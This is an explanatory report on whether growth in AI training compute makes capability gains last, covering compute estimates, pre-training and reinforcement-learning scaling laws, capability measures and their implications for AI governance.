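# Whether Growth in AI Training Compute Makes Capability Gains Last, and What Follows for Governance

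## What it would mean for AI capability gains to last

Training an AI model takes a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total is called the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, which learn to predict and produce text. Abilities have grown too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes leading systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and write working software from simple prompts, which no system could do reliably three years earlier.

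Suppose that more compute caused most of this improvement. One reader concludes that progress will continue, because companies can buy more compute. Another concludes that it will fade, because no input can grow fivefold a year for long. After ten years, it would be nearly ten million times its starting size. Both accept the same facts. Evidence can narrow the part of their disagreement that is about chips, money and research. The rest comes from the word "last", which people use for at least three different claims.

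### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. A training run's compute can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time.

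OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) works through the case of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its makers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. OpenAI assumed that the cards achieved a third of that speed. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so:

2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 0.33 × 475,200 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

We can also estimate the number by counting the operations in the network itself. AlexNet's makers showed it 1.2 million images 90 times each, and each showing took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs. Each pair is two operations, which doubles the count. Training also runs backwards through the network after each forward pass, and because the backward pass takes more computation, this triples the count. The total is again just under 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The agreement is reassuring, though OpenAI claimed accuracy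 only to within a factor of two or three, and the makers of today's largest models publish much less about their training runs than AlexNet's makers did.

A modern training run begins with pre-training, usually the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well it did. RL works especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Training compute includes the computation used in both stages.

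Inference compute is the compute used each time a finished model answers a query. One answer takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but models give so many answers that Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference took up most of the world's AI compute. Using more compute per answer can also make a model more capable. Reasoning systems, for example, do better on hard problems because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to later training stages and to extra compute at the time of use. Counting only pre-training compute therefore leaves out part of what developers now pay for.

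### The argument of 2018

The two readings go back to a short exchange about a single graph. In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing hardware doubles in power every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

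OpenAI thought training compute could keep growing because start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, companies could switch chips from inference to training, and the world was spending a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It expected cost and physics to limit this growth eventually, but wrote that as long as the trend held, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities".

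Later that year, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel took the same graph as a reason to be less impressed with AI. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised, because the systems at the end of the period were the same either way. Faster growth would also reach its limits sooner, a point for which Garfinkel relied on Ryan Carey's (2018) argument that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. Together, the two points suggest that progress will slow fairly soon, and that how far AI has come by then will be underwhelming.

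Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months goes through about three and a half doublings a year, while Moore's law gives half a doubling. If every doubling adds the same amount of capability, and nothing else adds any, a fall back to Moore's law would cut the pace of progress to a seventh. This estimate depends heavily on both assumptions, and the second is certainly false, because methods improve as well.

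Garfinkel regarded the gloomy reading as the default because of what happens in other fields. Spending on drug research has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed steady, and people in the industry treat this as a problem. Economists have similar concerns about rising research effort in agriculture and semiconductors. The view that rising inputs are good news in AI alone therefore needs an explanation.

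He considered one such explanation. It would require estimating the computing power that would match a human brain, showing that AI projects will reach it before growth stops, and showing that having it is nearly enough to train systems that do much of what people do. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing at once. *On AI and Compute*, a forum reply, granted that the trend would soon end but asked what would happen if the compute in AI systems had passed the brain's by then.

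The crux seems to be how long training compute can keep doubling. Even if each doubling adds little capability, enough doublings could still produce a very capable system, and Garfinkel's argument does not establish how many there will be. It does establish the narrower but useful point that fast growth in an input is not evidence of a high return on it. OpenAI's claim was conditional on the trend continuing and confident only about the short term, so the two pieces contradict each other less than their tone suggests.

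Predictions that this growth would soon end continued after 2018. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later wrote that it "cannot be sustained for long". Growth since 2020 has been fivefold a year, which is slower than the roughly tenfold a year on OpenAI's graph but still much faster than Moore's law.

### Three ways for a gain to last

OpenAI and Garfinkel were arguing about *lasting growth*, that is, whether capability keeps improving at something like its recent rate. *Lasting availability* instead means that a capability, once reached, stays usable and affordable even if progress stops. *Lasting lead* means that developers who spend more on compute stay ahead of those who spend less.

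An invented case shows how one of these can hold without another. A company trains a model called Heron, which checks the structural drawings of buildings as well as a good engineer does. The next year the company uses five times as much compute but gets nothing better, and neither does anyone else, ever. The company then publishes Heron's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, making it an open-weight model that anyone with suitable chips can run. Within a year, universities, ministries and every competitor have copies.

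Growth ended with Heron. The company has also lost its lead, because its rivals have the same model. But engineers will be able to use the capability for as long as somebody keeps a copy of the model and the hardware to run it.

If progress stalls just as before but the company keeps the parameters to itself and sells access, its lead lasts until a rival trains an equally capable model. Availability also depends on that one company, which could triple its price or go bankrupt.

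Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of how spending determines AI performance. A sum of money *i* buys a number of operations, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), which depends on the price of chips. Those operations yield a performance, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), which depends on the quality of the methods. Together these give *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, so any fixed performance gets cheaper to reach (the "access effect") and any fixed budget reaches a higher performance (the "performance effect").

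Large spenders benefit from the performance effect too. By the time a small laboratory can afford last year's capability, the leader has usually moved on to a new one, so capabilities can spread widely for years while the leader stays ahead. Heron's world is different because capability there has a ceiling. Cheaper chips and better methods still help the followers, but a leader at the ceiling cannot improve further.

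Performance can reach a ceiling, at least on narrow tasks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement there has almost no value. It is still unknown whether general-purpose models face a similar limit, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the slopes of their curves. They also point out that a firm can keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance by building the model into products that people already use.

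### Better methods, and how to measure capability

Garfinkel's argument concerned compute, which is one of several inputs to AI capability. Another is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods or data that reduce the compute needed for a given performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked the compute needed each year to match AlexNet's performance. Matching it took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

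Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer who used AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with 2019 methods was using the equivalent of about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP with 2012 methods. Effective compute can keep growing after training compute stops growing, which is the main reason capability gains could continue too.

The multiplier depends on the task, though. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports a 61-fold saving over three years for English-to-French translation and an eightfold saving in one year for the board game Go. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without the task and starting year it refers to.

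Capability is harder to measure than compute. One common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number per model. The reason for combining them is that individual tests wear out: once the best models score near 100%, a test can no longer tell them apart. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the expected score is

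score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the one with the shallower slope and 72% on the steeper one. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model "10% more capable" than another. The calculation doesn't include compute, so the index can be used to study how compute affects capability.

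The time horizon is a more intuitive measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how it calculates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

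A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. The model usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person would. The horizon also says little about work outside software. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts the horizon for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which is a problem because the newest models are the ones people most want to measure.

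"Something like its recent rate" also means different things on the two measures. Steady progress is a constant number of points a year on the ECI but a constant doubling time on the time horizon, so the horizon gains more hours each year than it did the year before. On a linear scale, steady progress therefore appears as a straight line for the ECI and a steepening curve for the time horizon.

### What a government would prepare for

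If capability gains last, a government's knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. It needs staff who can test new models as they appear, and rules that it can revise without starting again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because officials who act early may choose measures that fail or do harm, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. Each month of waiting carries more risk when capability grows faster.

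A lasting lead makes supervision easier, since new and dangerous capabilities will tend to appear first at the few companies that spend the most. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require those companies to evaluate their models and share what they find, and use the time before others catch up to build defences. For example, a leader's stronger model might find the flaws in widely used software before weaker models can exploit them. If the lead disappears, defenders lose this advantage, and safety depends on whether the capability itself favours attackers or defenders. Pilz and colleagues warn that it may heavily favour attackers in biology.

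Lasting availability calls for a different kind of work, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and its users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. The remaining option is to build resilience through sturdier infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can handle new kinds of incidents. Controlling chips helps less with this problem than one might hope. Sastry and colleagues favour chips as a point of control because officials can count them and deny people access to them, whereas trained models are easy to copy. Restricting chips can slow growth, change who leads, or limit how many copies of a model someone runs at once, but it does not remove the copies that already exist.

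A government that expected AI progress to stall might reasonably plan for fewer evaluators of new models. But it would be a mistake to cut spending on biosecurity or network defence for the same reason, because all existing copies of models would still work after a stall.

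## What scaling laws say about the return on more compute

Garfinkel argued in 2018 that fast growth in compute is not evidence of a high return on it. Scaling laws are the main attempt to measure that return. They are formulas that relate a model's error or score to the compute, data or parameters used. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to models too expensive to train as an experiment.

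### The law for pre-training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 1.94 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

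Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The terms with *N* and *D* are the penalties for too small a model and too little training, respectively. The constants *A* and *B* set the size of these penalties, and the exponents *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink. The best fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. More compute can remove only the part of the loss above *E*, called the reducible loss.

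Two models from Google's DeepMind show the terms at work. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their results, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same compute. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

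Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla, a quarter of its size, beat it on a wide range of tests.

Models like Gopher followed advice from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team using one fixed schedule for the size of the model's updates during training. This made a model stopped early look worse than one whose schedule suited the shorter run. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan's team therefore underestimated how well models do on less data, which contributed to the advice to grow models faster than data.

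The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users.

### What ten times the compute buys

Training compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*. To get the lowest loss from a given *C*, a developer should keep the two penalties in a fixed proportion, which means that *N*ᵅ has to grow in step with *D*ᵝ. Combining this with the fixed product *ND* gives an *N* that grows as *C* to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*). Both penalties then shrink together, and the law in two variables becomes a power law in compute alone:

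*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−*αβ*/(*α* + *β*))

With the fitted values, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, a 30% reduction. Chinchilla's reducible loss would fall from about 0.25 to 0.17, and its total loss from 1.94 to about 1.86, a drop of less than 4%.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times as much compute. Reaching that level takes 2.8 years if training compute grows fivefold a year, and 6.5 years if it only doubles each year. Halving the loss again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,100 times the original compute.

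These figures are rough because small changes in the exponent change them greatly. With an exponent of 0.18, halving would take 47 times the compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the original data and disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their estimates. Small changes in the exponent don't alter the general pattern that steady gains require steeply increasing compute.

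### One trend, several shapes

A 4% improvement in loss for ten times the money seems small compared with the progress people have seen in AI, partly because loss is an odd scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out how the same trend looks on other scales.

Suppose a test question needs *T* correct tokens in a row, each an independent draw. If *L* now stands for the reducible loss alone, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−*L*), and the chance of getting them all right is e^(−*LT*). This chance is close to zero when *LT* is large and close to one when *LT* is small, so a benchmark score follows an S-curve as compute multiplies. When *LT* is small, the error rate is about *LT*, so it halves whenever the reducible loss halves. Similarly, if one slip ruins a task of many steps, halving the error per step doubles the length of task that the model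 can finish at a given success rate.

The table follows an imaginary model that starts with *LT* = 4 and receives 90 times more compute in each row.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Steps on a log scale | Test score | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 90 | 1/2 | 1 | 14% | 2 |
| 8,100 | 1/4 | 2 | 37% | 4 |
| 730,000 | 1/8 | 3 | 61% | 8 |
| 66 million | 1/16 | 4 | 78% | 16 |
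| 5.9 billion | 1/32 | 5 | 88% | 32 |

All four columns describe the same model. From row to row, the improvements in loss shrink, the log scale rises by equal amounts, the test score rises faster and then more slowly, and the task length grows exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues note that capability indexes built from many benchmarks, like the ECI, also correlate strongly with the logarithm of compute. We would therefore expect such an index to rise in a straight line as compute multiplies every year and each added operation improves the model less.

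The derivation predicts the right shape of growth but far too slow a rate. If compute grows fivefold a year, it implies that task length grows about 28% a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, which is at least a tripling. Better methods make effective compute grow faster than raw compute, but even twelvefold yearly growth would lengthen tasks by only 47% a year. The later stages of training and extra compute per answer probably supply most of the difference. Real tasks also probably don't behave like chains of independent steps, since a programmer or a model that makes a mistake can often notice and fix it.

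### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, makes the pessimistic case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He accepts that AI has progressed impressively per year but considers its progress poor relative to the resources used.

In the law from Kaplan's team, total loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If we define accuracy as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but they rarely mean powers above 3. Ord adds that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, so one would expect a visible improvement with each model.

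Ord's factor of a million is much larger than the factor of 90 above because the two calculations halve different things. Kaplan's law has no floor, so Ord halves the whole loss, while the factor of 90 is for halving only the part above *E*. On Hoffmann's fit, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's whole loss, since the result would be 0.97 and the floor is 1.69. A floor also makes the loss curve bend on a graph where a power law would be straight, even when the reducible loss follows a perfect power law. Ord counts such a bend in the curve from Hoffmann's experiments as even worse scaling, but a floor could produce it. Hoffmann and colleagues did notice some slight curvature, so the floor may not account for all of the bend.

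Ord's claim about algorithmic progress is also open to dispute. He argues that better methods cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year but don't change the exponent, so the curve is as steep as before. Fogelson and colleagues cite more recent work which finds that much of this progress grows with scale, which in effect raises the exponent. With an exponent of 0.2, halving the reducible loss would take 32 times as much compute, rather than 90 times.

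The more basic reply is that loss is the wrong unit of value. Nobody pays for a lower loss. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks its work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each batch, so once the agent is nearly always right, improvement is worth little to her. The other wants to hand over the longest task possible, and goes on benefiting from each improvement. Their model, compute and loss are identical, and they would give opposite answers about whether scaling pays. (The same distinction affects whether a leading developer's advantage lasts.)

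CSET extrapolated a model's pass rates on a test and found that a billion-dollar version would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. But it suggested that small improvements might still unlock valuable or risky capabilities. Users had meanwhile beaten both figures by finding better ways to apply existing models.

Ord grants most of this. He writes that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures, and that a system able to replace more than half of human labour could justify enormous costs. The rest of the paradox is Garfinkel's old point, now with numbers, that the price of each further gain is steep and fairly predictable. If 90 times as much compute cost 90 times as much money, the next halving would have to be worth about 90 times the last one for the investment to look equally good. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce the value required,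 but they don't remove the requirement.

### Does reinforcement learning scale any better?

Scaling laws for pre-training leave out reinforcement learning, whose early returns were very large. Epoch AI, in a post with policy writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions and o1-high scored 77%, though the extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high write much longer answers.

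Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large systematic study of how such returns develop. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems, had the model attempt each one 16 times at regular intervals, and fitted this curve to its average pass rate *R*:

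*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the pass rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, and *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. (*A* and *B* here are unrelated to the *A* and *B* in Hoffmann's formula.) With *B* = 2, close to the value for the team's best recipe in one comparison, a run has made 80% of its eventual gain at twice *C*ₘ, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

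In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a much larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

The ceiling applies only to a given model, dataset and recipe, and Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one set-up. Allowing longer answers slowed training at first but led to a higher ceiling, and so did larger batches of problems. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance using a sixth of the RL compute. A developer who hits the ceiling can therefore try changes like these or return to pre-training for a better starting model.

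The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves measure improvement on a familiar kind of question. The successful forecasts also reached only two to three times beyond the fitted data. Epoch AI reported that RL compute for reasoning was growing tenfold every three to five months, or doubling every four to seven weeks. A forecast that holds for one doubling is useful for planning the second half of a training run, but it is little help in predicting the next generation of models.

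*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from much less data. It starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with its o1 model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Using 100 times more compute per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, which is about half the slope on a logarithmic axis. Raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL training would therefore take 10,000 times more compute. A later graph for the o3 model, in which 10,000 times more RL training compute raised the score from 26% to 88%, is roughly consistent with this.

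He then compared this with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. By two earlier estimates, an equal gain from inference takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same gain from RL alone takes a million times more RL compute.

Scaling up RL still looked worthwhile because RL started as such a small share of training compute. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount. When RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. Ord read a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4 had reached this equal split in July 2025, and concluded that RL was near "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

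Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's framing but doubts his numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axes, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a handful of points. Methods have also improved since. In the results from Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one, although at much smaller scale. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, doubling the slope would reduce the compute multiple needed for a given gain to its square root, so Ord's 10,000 would become 100 and his million would become 1,000.

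The cost argument seems sound whichever slope is right, since a tenfold increase in the largest expense is a lot of money. The factor of 10,000 is much weaker evidence, because it comes from two early models' results on one kind of test, at a time when their developer had little reason to economise on RL.

The most recent work examines what the extra RL compute changes. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The most common pattern was a higher chance of solving a problem on the first attempt and a lower chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. This is what one would expect if RL mostly made a model more likely to use strategies it already had. In one model's solutions, the average number of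 distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after.

The pre-trained model did not always set the limit of what RL could add. On a planning task, training on mathematics raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In addition, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, though more attempts might have produced some of these strategies.

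Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically why an S-curve with a ceiling and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can each approximate RL progress over a limited range. When they used such curves to predict later training, reliability varied with the training problems and the type of test. The choice of curve makes little difference to a short forecast but a very large difference to a long one, so a good fit over a short range doesn't show whether a ceiling is near.

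### Compute spent on each answer

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that RL matters mainly because it lets a model make good use of longer reasoning. In his o1 example, chains of reasoning became about 30 times longer, and the extra length raised the score much more than the training did at a fixed length.

Scores on reasoning tests commonly rise from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, though some combinations of model and test level off sooner. Fogelson and colleagues describe the same general pattern of predictable gains over a wide range, followed by diminishing returns. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but someone has to pay for longer reasoning every time. Epoch AI argues that this burden fades because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly five to ten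 times a year. It adds that benchmarks may overstate the capabilities of the small, cheap models behind that trend.

Ord also assumes that pre-training has stalled as a source of gains, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that more pre-training compute still improves models.

### When new text runs short

Hoffmann's law assumes that a developer can always find more text. If Chinchilla's developers had been limited to 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty would have stayed at 0.163 however large they made the model. An infinitely large model would have reached a loss of 1.853 according to the formula, which is about what ten times the compute achieves when model and data grow together.

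Training on the same text several times helps, but Hoffmann's formula cannot tell a repeated token from a new one. It also cannot represent overfitting, in which a large model memorises its examples and does worse on fresh ones. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a replacement that separates *D*, the number of different examples, from *T*, the number of examples seen including repeats:

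*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*T*^*β* + *c* × *N*^*γ*/*D*^*δ*

*L*₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and *h* is a sum of penalties. The first two terms of *h* resemble Hoffmann's penalties for a small model and for brief training. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which increases with model size and decreases with the number of distinct examples. When *h* is small and every example is new, the formula nearly reduces to Hoffmann's.

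Repeating the training data can remove the penalty for brief training but not the one for overfitting. So any fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which larger models do worse even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu observed this with small networks that classify handwritten digits, where the best size for 60,000 training images was around 250,000 parameters.

They compared their formula with five others on nine sets of training runs, including five published sets for language models. For each set, they held back roughly the 10% of runs that used the most compute or the most data, then predicted the losses of those runs from the rest. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons. But only one of the published language-model sets includes repeated data, so there is still little evidence about repetition at large scale.

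Under the better fit, a developer who runs out of new text can still use more compute to lower the loss for a while by making extra passes over old data, but the loss approaches a floor above *E* that only new data can lower. How soon this matters depends on how much usable text exists and how well developers can generate their own.

### Beyond the fitted range

The best evidence that the pre-training law extrapolates is Chinchilla. One of the three sets of experiments behind its design used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP per run. Chinchilla was trained with the same budget as Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, which is nearly 200 times the top of that range. It confirmed the prediction that a smaller model trained on more data would outperform Gopher at that budget. But this tested how to divide compute between model size and data, so it is weaker evidence that the loss keeps falling at the same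 rate as compute grows. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, already some 35 times the budget at which the prediction was tested.

The fitting procedure does not explain why the curve has its shape, so it cannot be used to predict where that shape would change. Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds only for one family of models, one kind of data and one training recipe. A better recipe changes the constants and needs a new fit, and an entirely different approach might follow a different law. Ord regards the human mind as proof that more efficient learning is possible, since people reach general intelligence without reading the internet. So although he is pessimistic about current scaling, he allows for a sudden jump in capability if somebody finds a more efficient method and runs it in data centres built for the old one.

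Economic value is even further from what these laws measure. Predicting whether companies will pay for the next tenfold increase in compute requires knowing how loss or pass rates translate into useful work, and how useful work translates into revenue. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure of AI capability because exponential spending can continue only while revenue grows fast enough to justify it. If revenue grows too slowly, investors may refuse to fund a larger training run even if the scaling law would still hold at that size.

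## How compute and capability have grown together since 2020

A scaling law comes from experiments in which one team varies the compute and keeps most other things the same. The effect of compute is harder to isolate in the models that companies release, because each new one also differs in its methods and data. But these models reach sizes that nobody would pay for as an experiment, and their scores show how capability has changed in practice as compute has grown.

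### Ten thousand times the compute

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. It finds a similar pace over a longer period, with compute for notable AI models of every kind growing 4.4-fold a year since 2010. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI compared four ways of choosing which models to count and found growth of four to five times a year with each.

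OpenAI has published neither the number of parameters nor the number of training tokens for GPT-4, so outsiders have to estimate its compute from the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that speed for 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds, the total is:

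25,000 × (3.1 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The achieved speed is a guess, and a different guess could easily change the result by half. Errors of this size matter a lot when comparing two models but have little effect on the trend. If every recent estimate were half or double the true value, yearly growth would be about 5.6-fold or 4.4-fold, respectively, instead of fivefold.

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip for leading models since 2018. The last column shows each factor's share of the growth in training compute, calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

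| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack one or more of the figures. Developers also used a slightly larger share of each chip's top speed, but the data on this cover only 22 models.

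Nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute came from using more chips and running them for longer, which raises costs, while faster chips may not. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

### The missing figures for 2026

The data in this series are weakest for the most recent models. The leading closed models of 2026 have no published compute estimates, and the largest run that Epoch AI lists is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the model's training run as its largest ever, with more than 100,000 chips.

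The number of chips allows only a rough calculation of training compute. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that the GPUs were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, 100,000 of them produce about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and would match Grok 4's training compute in 70 days. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, so we can't tell whether Astra set a record for training compute.

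OpenAI's training compute has probably not kept up with the fivefold yearly trend. Three and a half years of such growth from GPT-4, released in March 2023, would lead to a model trained with 280 times as much compute, or about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would take 100,000 chips more than two years, or more than one year if a coarser number format doubled their speed. The comparison is demanding because GPT-4 was unusually large for its date, and "more than 100,000" chips could mean considerably more. Still, the gap is large enough to doubt that OpenAI's recent models have followed the fivefold trend.

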